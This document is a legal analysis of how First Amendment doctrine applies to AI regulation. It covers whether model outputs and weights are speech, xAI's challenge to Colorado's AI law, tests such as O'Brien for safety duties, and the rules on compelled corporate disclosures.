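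According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, Fletcher compared source code to mathematicians' equations and distinguished it from code that only machines read. That distinction would weaken an AI developer's free speech claim, because a model's weights are produced by training rather than written by a person, and even specialists can interpret only small parts of them. The training program is easier to describe as a text for human readers, but safety laws mostly concern the resulting model.

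*Bernstein* is also weaker authority than its reputation suggests. Judge Myron Bright cast one of the two majority votes but saw merit in the dissent, according to Internet Library. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug, 1999). The government then relaxed its export rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

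A second challenge to the same rules produced a precedent that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The trial court found that source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), because programmers use source code to exchange ideas about programming. But it also said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and it called for intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would meet that standard.

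The Second Circuit did reach that second step in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a federal ban on distributing such tools. The court agreed that computer programs can be speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did when somebody ran it. On this reasoning, a state can regulate a program's function even though the program also expresses ideas, if the law passes intermediate scrutiny.

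*Encryption Source Code* (Post, 2000) discusses Lee Tien's argument for extending the First Amendment presumptively to all speech acts. That rule would help a developer less than it might seem, since Corley lost even though the First Amendment covered his program.

### From prescription data to news feeds

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) offers developers a broader principle. A Vermont law had barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescribing habits for use in drug marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. A company that turns trillions of words into a model could argue that it is creating and disseminating information.

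*Sorrell* fits this argument poorly because Vermont had singled out marketing by drug companies while letting others use the same records. The Court objected to that choice of message and speaker, and it declined to decide whether such data deserved less protection than other information. It also repeated that government may regulate commerce in ways that burden speech incidentally. For instance, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of what content a model is trained to produce, so it looks more like the hiring law than Vermont's.

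*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which sent the social media cases back to the lower courts, also contains the Court's fullest discussion of editing by algorithm. Texas and Florida had limited large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. Five justices said that when Facebook or YouTube compiles a feed under its own content standards, it engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor, even though other people wrote the posts. They expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

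Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but doubted that its reasoning would cover every use of AI. She imagined a platform whose owners use a large language model to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. She left open whether a person with First Amendment rights would then have chosen to exclude a particular view, but suggested that technology might weaken the link between a decision to remove something and any human being's right to make it. The question is harder for a chatbot, because it composes text as well as selecting it.

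Six months later, in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices doubted that a rule about corporate ownership directly regulated expression, but they assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. Congress was worried that China could collect data on some 170 million American users, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos. A state defending a cybersecurity rule for AI companies could likewise concede, for the sake of argument, that the rule affects some speech, and then justify it on grounds unrelated to that speech.

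### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

A model has no constitutional rights of its own, so if its answers are protected, the right must belong to its developer or its users.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They think developers may have speech interests in what their models produce, but put more weight on users' rights to receive information and to speak, since users often write with a chatbot's help. The main precedent for the right to receive information is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that held up foreign communist propaganda in the mail until the addressee asked for it. The law violated the addressees' First Amendment rights, even though the foreign publishers had none in America.

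Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's answers are no more its developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents', because developers design chatbots to be able to say practically anything, including things that no employee has thought of or would endorse. The answers are not the user's speech either, since asking a question does not make someone the author of the reply. Salib accepts that users have an interest in reading the answers, but he thinks this calls only for intermediate protection, the kind given to activities that make speech possible.

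Two newer articles also argue against treating a model's output as protected speech. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose that a communication counts as speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it. Developers fail this test because they cannot predict a model's words. In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison go further than Salib, arguing that there is no speech without an intention to communicate, so users have no speech right to receive a model's output.

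The argument from users' rights is the hardest of these to dismiss. Under *Lamont*, the speaker does not need constitutional protection, and a reader gains as much from a clear explanation of inflation whether or not a person wrote it. Salib's supporters can reply that the pamphlets in *Lamont* still had human authors who meant something by them. No appellate court has decided whether that matters. Salib's comparison with a child, however, works badly when a company has trained its model to give one particular answer to a political question, because that answer may express the company's view quite precisely.

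A federal court in Florida faced the issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its app with video games and other protected media without explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

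*Garcia* resolves little, though state lawyers will quote it. It was an early ruling by a trial judge in a suit for damages, and she left the question open for later. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*), so no appeal will clarify it.

### Calling speech conduct

The most important recent decision, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), concerns therapy. Colorado forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who treats clients only by talking to them, challenged the ban as applied to her. The lower courts described her work as professional conduct and used rational basis review. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it "treatment". Even if a law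 mostly covers physical acts, a court has to ask whether it regulates speech in the case before it.

Gorsuch described two situations in which a law may restrict speech along with conduct and still avoid strict scrutiny:

- The law restricts the speech only because it is closely bound up with unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband.
- The law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires may be enforced against someone who burns a flag in protest.

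NetChoice, the internet trade group that brought the *Moody* case, reads the *Chiles* decision to mean that states can no longer defend internet laws by relabeling speech as conduct. That is probably right for rules about what a chatbot may say on politics, if a court treats the answers as speech. A state could not then avoid review by calling such a rule a "product standard". But the reading is too broad for AI regulation as a whole. The opinion repeatedly stressed that Chiles only spoke, whereas a developer that leaves its model weights on a poorly secured server is not speaking to anyone.

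*Chiles* also makes it harder for a state to obtain a special, lenient rule for AI speech. The Supreme Court will recognize a new category of less protected speech only if there is persuasive evidence of a long tradition of regulating it. Colorado failed this test partly because the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates from 1976. A state regulating chatbots would have even less history to cite, so it would do better to argue that the activity is not speech, or that the law has nothing to do with the activity's message.

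Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, left states some room to regulate speech based on its content. She wrote that a law that restricts a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise a harder question, and that strict scrutiny may be unnecessary where there is no realistic danger of officials suppressing ideas. Colorado's ban did favor a viewpoint, since a counselor could help a client accept a gay identity but could not help him try to change it. A rule against giving out recipes for nerve gas is based on content, but it does not clearly silence one side of a public debate. However, only two justices took this position, and Gorsuch's opinion states the general rule that laws based on content get strict scrutiny.

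### xAI's claim that design is expression

Elon Musk's company xAI has made the most ambitious speech argument of any AI developer, against a Colorado law, SB24-205. The law would require developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It addresses unfair treatment, not catastrophes, but xAI's argument would apply to much more than discrimination rules.

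xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) starts from how a model is made. Developers choose the training data, write sample answers and decide which outputs to reward. They also write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every query, and add filters that block some replies. To show how these choices affect the result, xAI imagines an Oklahoma City developer who dislikes the Denver Nuggets. By fine-tuning on selected data, he gets his model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić.

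xAI concludes from such examples that every choice it makes in developing its model, Grok, is an expressive act. It cites its public instructions for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated, and notes that rival models answer the same questions differently. The company argues that strict scrutiny applies because Colorado's law would force it to retrain or constrain Grok. It also argues that the law is based on content, because it covers answers about hiring but not about protein folding, and on viewpoint, because it exempts efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI says users would also lose access to answers that Grok would otherwise have given them.

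Some groups that favor light regulation support the theory. NetChoice says every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgment. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, compares developers to newspapers and parade organizers. It also warns that if one government has the power to embed progressive views in models, another could use that power to embed different ones, and it raises similar concerns about President Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The warning is fair, and it is a reason not to dismiss xAI's case because of its politics.

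The best reply is that "every choice" is far too broad. Car designers and architects also make value judgments when they weigh safety against cost or style, but courts do not apply strict scrutiny to building codes. xAI's list of decisions includes whether to install a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon of mass destruction. If that is an editorial choice in the same sense as a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page, a state could regulate hardly any engineering decision in the ordinary way.

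xAI's own account of training also helps Colorado. The company says that a model learns its weights through an iterative process, without explicit human-defined rules, and may then behave in ways that nobody intended. It is difficult to call those behaviors the developer's message. *Moody* protected companies that applied content standards to posts, and Barrett's doubts begin where people stop making such decisions.

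SB24-205 also covers much that is not conversation. When a lender uses a model's score to turn down an applicant, the state can object to the refusal, whatever opinion the score expresses. The law's exemption for diversity is a problem for Colorado, however. If a court treats the affected outputs as speech, the exemption makes the law appear to favor some viewpoints over others, and such laws are unlikely to survive under *Chiles*.

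xAI is therefore on firm ground when it defends a deliberate decision to make Grok take a certain line on a disputed question. It is on much weaker ground when it extends the same protection to all of Grok's development. The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side but relied only on equal protection, according to National Law Review, so it did not ask the court to accept the speech theory. In April 2026 the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of both sides, as Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, records, before anybody had ruled on it.

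### Four duties under the *O'Brien* test

When a law regulates conduct that may also be expressive, courts use a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever people meant by burning them. Such a law is valid if:

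1. it is within the government's constitutional power;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
4. the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

The fourth condition is less strict than it sounds, because later cases, including *TikTok*, require no more under it than intermediate scrutiny usually does. If the third condition isn't met, courts apply strict scrutiny instead. Some conduct has so little to do with expression that the test doesn't apply. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookstore where prostitution was taking place, without requiring the state to justify the effect on book sales.

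**A duty to secure weights.** *Arcara* would probably defeat a challenge to this duty. Encryption, access controls and staff background checks have nothing to do with a model's output, and newspapers must likewise obey the fire code. A developer could object that a law aimed only at AI companies singles out a medium of expression, as Minnesota did with a tax on paper and ink that the Court struck down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). At most, that argument would lead a court to apply the *O'Brien* test. The law would pass because stolen weights could let criminals remove a model's safeguards, and securing the weights leaves the developer free to say anything it likes.

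The analysis changes if "securing" weights means a developer may not publish them. Some companies release their weights for anyone to download, and researchers study them to learn how models work. A ban would resemble the export rules in *Junger*. The state would rely on *Corley* and argue that it objects to what people can do with the weights, which is a good argument if the state has evidence of the danger. An exception for qualified researchers would help the state show that the ban restricts the exchange of ideas no more than necessary.

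**A duty to test for bioweapons capability.** Testers ask the model questions about pathogens and judge whether its answers would help someone build a weapon. A developer could call the duty content-based, since it concerns one subject and testers have to read the answers. But a duty only to evaluate the model doesn't forbid any answer or favor any view about biology. Its purpose is to find out what the model can do, so it would very likely satisfy the third condition. Preventing mass death is also among the most substantial interests a state can have.

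Research on compute thresholds counts for little under rational basis review, but it could matter somewhat here. The state has to show that testing furthers its interest, so it would have to explain why it tests only models above 10^26 operations if smaller ones are just as capable. A court probably would not strike down the law over this gap, because a law that leaves out some dangerous models burdens less speech.

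If the state also ordered the developer to stop its model from giving such answers, courts would review the order more strictly, because the harm would come from what the words teach. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied demanding scrutiny to a federal ban on "material support" for terrorist groups, because the government was threatening to prosecute people for giving expert advice. It upheld the ban, even though the advice was about settling disputes peacefully. The state could much more easily defend a ban on instructions for spreading a deadly virus.

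New York's law now places mild conditions on releasing a model. They amount to paperwork and a payment, and no official decides whether the model is fit to release. Prior restraint doctrine mainly concerns officials' power to refuse permission. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), a case about newspaper rack permits, the Supreme Court explained that a licensing law can face a facial challenge when it is closely tied to expression and gives officials room to censor. The Court contrasted such laws with ordinary building permits.

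A rule that no one may release a model until an agency finds it safe would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Developers would invoke *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore exhibitor had shown a film without first submitting it to state censors. The Court held that a censor bears the burden of going to court and proving that a film is unprotected, that it may block the film only for a brief, fixed period in the meantime, and that a judge must promptly issue a final ruling. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher held the encryption rules to similar requirements. A rule that let an agency spend a year deciding whether a model poses an "unreasonable" risk would have the same faults she found in the encryption rules.

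The state would answer that it licenses medicines and aircraft in this way, and that it is judging a product's capabilities, not the opinions in its output. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court said that content-neutral permit schemes need clear standards and access to a court, but not all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. The applicable rule would depend on what the agency examines. If it measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, *Thomas* and *Corley* are the closer precedents. If it reads a model's answers and refuses permission because of the information in them, the scheme starts to resemble censorship.

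Even then, the state might not always lose. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after other people published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. The case is weak precedent, but it suggests that judges who believe a catastrophe is possible may accept a restraint they would otherwise reject.

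**A duty to change outputs on contested topics.** A state might require chatbots to present its preferred account of affirmative action or climate policy. This duty is the most vulnerable of the four to challenge. It fails *O'Brien*'s third condition because the state's only interest is in getting users to read different opinions. If the answers are the developer's speech, or if users have a full right to receive them, the law faces strict scrutiny and, after *Chiles*, would almost certainly be struck down.

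Even if a state persuaded a court that a model's outputs are not speech, a law aimed at the opinions they express might still be struck down. Burning a flag is conduct, but in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the Supreme Court barred Texas from punishing it for the message it sent. A developer could make the same argument about a model, at least if it had deliberately trained the model to take a position. Adding deadlines, clear standards and a right of appeal can repair a licensing scheme, but not a law whose whole purpose is to replace one opinion with another.

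## When may the state make a company publish facts about its product?

The safety framework that a developer must publish is speech, whether or not the model itself is, because it consists of statements addressed to the public. The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. If courts treated every compelled statement like that motto, ingredient lists and cigarette warnings would have to pass strict scrutiny.

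Most of them don't have to, because the Court gives commercial speech less protection than other speech. When a company challenges a disclosure duty, the judge makes up to four decisions:

1. Does the law compel speech? A duty to address the public does. Judges disagree about some duties to report to a government agency.
2. Is the speech commercial? If it isn't, the law faces strict scrutiny and will probably fail.
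3. Is the required statement purely factual and uncontroversial? If it isn't, the state must satisfy the Central Hudson test, a form of intermediate scrutiny.
4. If it is, does the more lenient Zauderer review apply? Some judges reserve Zauderer for laws against misleading advertising and use Central Hudson for everything else.

A judge who finds that a law passes Central Hudson can skip the last two decisions, since the law would also pass the easier test.

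### The two tests

In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that barred electric utilities from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The justices accepted that saving energy was a good reason for a rule, but this one also stopped utilities from advertising efficient devices such as heat pumps. The decision set out four conditions:

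1. The speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails this condition, the First Amendment does not protect it and the state may ban it.
2. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the speech.
3. The law directly advances that interest.
4. The law is not more extensive than necessary to serve it.

The Supreme Court later held in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) that the state must show that the harm is real and that the law will materially reduce it. The state can rely on studies from other places, and sometimes on history and common sense. The Court had already relaxed the last condition in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), requiring only a reasonable fit between the law and its aim, so the state need not choose the mildest possible rule.

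*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a test for compelled disclosures that is easier for the state to meet than the test for restrictions on advertising. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, placed a newspaper advertisement for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still have to pay the costs of the lawsuit. Ohio reprimanded him for the omission and for including a drawing of the device. The Supreme Court upheld the reprimand for the omission because few readers know the difference between fees and costs, and an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts about the terms of his services. It rejected the reprimand for the drawing.

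Under Zauderer review, a compelled disclosure stands if:

1. it is purely factual;
2. it is uncontroversial;
3. it is reasonably related to the state's interest, which in Zauderer's case was preventing deception;
4. it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

A law can still fail the last condition. San Francisco required advertisements for sugary drinks to carry a health warning covering a fifth of the ad. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit blocked the rule because the city had not shown that it needed such a large warning.

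### Is the speech commercial?

The traditional definition of commercial speech is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) concerned a contraceptive maker's pamphlets about venereal disease and family planning. It gives three signs of commercial speech for harder cases, none of them decisive: the speech is an advertisement, it refers to a particular product, and the speaker has an economic motive.

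These tests suit voluntary advertising better than compulsory reports. The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about drug prices, observed that a report to an agency is not an advertisement and that companies file it because they have to, not to make money. The Ninth Circuit therefore also treats speech as commercial if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. The most important question for disclosure laws in the western states is now how broadly this test applies.

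Two decisions from 2024 show the limits of the state's power to compel disclosure. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to send the state their terms of service and to report whether and how they defined five categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to report what they did about each category and how many posts they had flagged. The state then published the reports. X Corp., which owns the network formerly called Twitter, sued, and the trial judge upheld the law under Zauderer.

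The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It accepted that terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that the reports on each category were not, because they would reveal a company's opinions about its rules and its reasons for them. Companies had to describe their practices in categories that California had chosen, and any answer would bring criticism, even that they did not define hate speech. The panel applied strict scrutiny and ruled against California because the state could have required companies to disclose their existing policies without asking them to take a position on those categories.

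*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law on children's privacy and safety online. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess in writing how it might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. It had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The Ninth Circuit held that this compelled businesses to give opinions on a disputed public question and turned them into censors for the state. The assessments had too little to do with any sale to count as commercial speech, so the court applied strict scrutiny. It blocked the requirement, reasoning that California could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters or taught parents to use them.

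California argued that the First Amendment does not apply to reports that the government keeps confidential. The court rejected this argument, so a state cannot avoid free speech review merely by requiring companies to report to the government instead of the public.

### Is it factual and uncontroversial?

A true disclosure can still be too controversial for Zauderer to apply. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law on pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion. The law required licensed clinics to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number. The Court held 5–4 that the law was likely unconstitutional. Zauderer did not apply, because the notice described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The notice also failed intermediate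 scrutiny, partly because California could have advertised the services itself.

Unlicensed centers had to say that they had no medical license. Although this was a fact about the center itself, the Court held that the requirement would fail even under Zauderer. California had given only a hypothetical reason for it, and a center that put up a billboard with the words "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement, in some counties in many languages. The Court also said that it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It did not say how long a warning must have been considered permissible to qualify, which makes it hard for a state regulating something new to rely on this exception.

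The Ninth Circuit first read *NIFLA* narrowly. Berkeley required cell phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The industry said phones were safe and the notice suggested otherwise. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the court upheld the ordinance under *Zauderer*, holding that protecting health was a sufficient reason even though nobody had been deceived. It found the notice literally true, noting that federal regulators already made manufacturers give similar advice. It also found that the subject was not controversial in *NIFLA*'s sense, because the notice did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute.

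Two later cases extended "controversial" to disputes among scientists. Both arose from Proposition 65, a California law that requires warnings about chemicals the state lists as causing cancer. Acrylamide forms naturally when people fry potatoes or roast coffee, and the state listed it because it causes cancer in laboratory animals. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order barring new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning. The court reasoned that consumers who read that a chemical is "known" to cause cancer would think this meant cancer in people, and scientists dispute whether acrylamide causes cancer in people.

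Glyphosate, a common weedkiller, was on the list because an international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and others disagreed. California offered to rewrite the warning to describe the disagreement, but in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit still refused, two to one, to apply *Zauderer*. It also held that the warning failed *Central Hudson*, because the state could have posted the information on its own website instead of making sellers say something they believed was false.

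The glyphosate decision is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, because the phone companies also thought that the required notice misrepresented the science. Perhaps the best distinction is that Berkeley's notice reported what a federal guideline said, whereas the glyphosate warning reported a contested conclusion about cancer. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) suggests another distinction, that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. The paper presents this as a pattern, not a rule, and Berkeley's notice is an exception. But the pattern explains why a cancer warning is harder to defend than a list of ingredients.

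### Oregon's drug-price reports

*Stolfi* concerned whether a state can make a company explain its decisions as well as report its figures. Oregon's 2018 law applies when a drug that costs at least $100 a month goes up in price by 10 percent or more in a year. The manufacturer must then report prices, production and marketing costs, revenue, profit, the ten highest prices it charged abroad, and the "factors that contributed to the price increase". An agency posts the information online, except for most trade secrets.

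Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug makers' trade association, brought a facial challenge to Oregon's reporting requirement in 2019. The trial judge agreed that the reports were commercial speech but refused to apply Zauderer because the law made companies justify themselves on a controversial topic. He struck down the requirement under Central Hudson because Oregon had no data showing that it would lower drug prices.

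In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed, 2–1. Judge Lucy Koh began her opinion by asking whether a duty to report to an agency compels speech in the constitutional sense, a question most disclosure cases skip. PhRMA said that it always does, so every such law needs strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Oregon said that strict scrutiny should apply only when the state demands a political or ideological statement.

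Koh thought Oregon had the better argument. The Eighth Circuit had taken this view in *United States v. Sindel* (1995), about a tax form on cash payments, and so had the D.C. Circuit in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), about investment managers' quarterly reports on the shares they hold. The Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) also supports this view. The Court said North Carolina could not make professional fundraisers tell each potential donor what share of earlier donations had reached charities, but it could require them to file that information and publish it itself. PhRMA's rule would also subject Form 990, on which charities report their finances and activities to the tax authorities, to strict scrutiny, because much of what charities report isn't commercial.

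Koh read *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* as cases about forced opinions on political subjects, not about reporting in general. But her discussion does not bind later panels, because she decided that Oregon would win even under PhRMA's approach.

The Ninth Circuit first held that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs on sale, which helps buyers negotiate. A company's distribution costs mean little outside the sale of its product, unlike the meaning of hate speech, which people argue about whether or not they use X. The companies also did not have to express an opinion about their prices, since the factors they had considered were historical fact. Oregon's lawyer said that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be a sufficient answer.

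The majority then applied Central Hudson, without deciding whether Zauderer would have been enough:

- Oregon had a substantial interest in reducing the advantage that drug makers have over buyers who know less about costs and prices. The state is a large buyer itself, and spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs in 2022.
- The law directly advanced this interest as a matter of common sense. The trial judge had asked for proof that prices would fall, but Oregon had promised only better-informed buyers.
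- The fit was reasonable. PhRMA's only complaint was that the law spared other companies in the supply chain, and a legislature may deal with a problem in stages. Publication by the state also left manufacturers free to tell their own story.

Oregon's choice of goal mattered because if it had defended the law as a way to cut prices, it would have needed evidence that the law did so. The court mentioned a brief reporting that 79 percent fewer drugs reached Vermont's reporting threshold in the four years after that state passed a similar law. Oregon didn't need this evidence, which is thin because it shows only a correlation in one small state.

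Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech claim. He thought Oregon could probably demand prices, sales revenue and time on the market, but not the reasons for a price increase. A customer buying a Ford pickup, he wrote, does not expect the dealer to reveal management's estimates of what competitors will charge. In his view, such information is not a term of the deal, so it isn't commercial speech, and Oregon had not claimed that its law could survive strict scrutiny. Bea also saw no real difference from *X Corp.*, where the companies had to give their reasons to the state, which would then publish them.

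Health warnings weaken the pickup example, because sellers don't volunteer those either, and courts often treat them as commercial speech. Bea's stronger objection is that "closely tethered" to a sale is a vague standard. Almost everything a company does affects what it sells, and the majority left later judges to decide how close the connection must be. The dispute over reasons has less practical effect in Oregon, because the agency changed its regulation during the appeal and now asks for the narrative explanation only "voluntarily", though the statute still requires companies to report the factors.

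The court also rejected PhRMA's claim that publishing trade secrets would always take property without compensation. PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision (No. 25-1018). *Stolfi* binds trial judges in California, where most large AI developers are headquartered.

### California's emissions and climate-risk reports

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which raised the question of how loosely a required disclosure can be tied to a company's product. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing about them. SB 253 covers about 1,971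 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

The challengers argued that SB 253 and SB 261 made companies express "the State's preferred views on climate change", according to a motion quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. In August 2025 a trial judge in Los Angeles refused to block either law. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he reviewed SB 253 under Zauderer because it requires factual and uncontroversial data, but found that SB 261 requires subjective predictions.

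The appeals court divided the laws differently. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains SB 253's three "scopes" of emissions. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes how the court treated each requirement.

| Requirement | What a company must disclose | Commercial speech? | Outcome |
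|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scope 1 | Emissions from sources it owns or controls | Yes | Passed intermediate scrutiny; stays in force |
| SB 253, Scope 2 | Emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys | Yes | Passed intermediate scrutiny; stays in force |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers | No | Failed strict scrutiny; likely unconstitutional |
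| SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change, and its response to them | No | Failed strict scrutiny; likely unconstitutional |

The majority held that disclosing a company's own emissions is commercial speech, because those emissions are facts that bear on its operations and on decisions to invest in it. It found the requirement well enough tailored to California's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions. But emissions by independent suppliers and customers had too little to do with the company's own operations and transactions. SB 261 failed because it required companies to make predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments about climate risk and business strategy.

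A disclosure law can therefore fail even if it requires only numbers. Scope 3 figures involve more estimation than the others but are just as numerical. The law failed at the second of the judge's four decisions, so the court didn't have to decide whether the figures were factual and uncontroversial. The court's line is also debatable on its own terms. Most of the emissions connected with a gasoline car come from driving it, and these fall under the manufacturer's Scope 3. A buyer may well care more about them than about the emissions from heating the factory.

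Judge Mark Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked all of SB 253. In his view, emissions data for a whole company do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. His objection has some force, because the *Stolfi* court relied on Oregon's reports being about particular drugs that people could buy. The *Sanchez* majority extended that reasoning from products to companies and from customers to investors.

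Companies have reason to take the ruling seriously when working out what they must publish, but it is not final. It decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues. The trial court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be severed from the rest of SB 253. Requests for rehearing were due by November 23, unless the court extended the deadline.

### Should Zauderer cover more than deception?

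The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules under *Zauderer* only when they corrected misleading advertising. It did so in *Zauderer* itself and in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), where law firms that advertised debt relief had to say that it might involve bankruptcy. Some judges and many business groups conclude that *Zauderer* should apply only to such rules. In *Zauderer*, the Court referred to the state's interest in preventing deception, and in *United States v. United Foods* (2001), it declined to apply *Zauderer* to a requirement that mushroom growers pay for generic advertisements, partly because the payments did not prevent deception.

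There is also an argument from principle. A business that has misled its customers has created the need for a correction. But if the state can compel factual statements for any reasonable purpose, it can make a business that has misled nobody carry the government's message, as long as the message is phrased as fact. California's notice about abortion services, for example, was entirely accurate. Governments can usually spread the facts themselves through their own websites and advertising.

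The reply is that, under the reasoning of the 1985 decision, a seller loses little by having to state a plain fact about its product, and this is equally true when the purpose is to protect health. A narrow reading of *Zauderer* would also put many familiar rules in doubt. Nutrition labels must state how much fat is in a yogurt, even if the manufacturer has never claimed it was low in fat. Public companies must describe the main risks to their business in annual reports, even if nobody has accused them of fraud. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), judges on the First Circuit said there were "literally thousands" of such regulations, including those requiring accident reports and tax returns, and that it was a mistake to think these routine rules need extensive free speech analysis. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow view a minority position but warn that it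 could unsettle product labeling if it became more widely accepted.

*Moody v. NetChoice* gives this side some support. The justices told the lower courts to ask whether Texas and Florida unduly burdened expression by making platforms explain why they had removed a post. They cited *Zauderer* for that question, even though neither state was correcting a misleading advertisement. The citation was brief, however, not a considered ruling on *Zauderer*'s scope.

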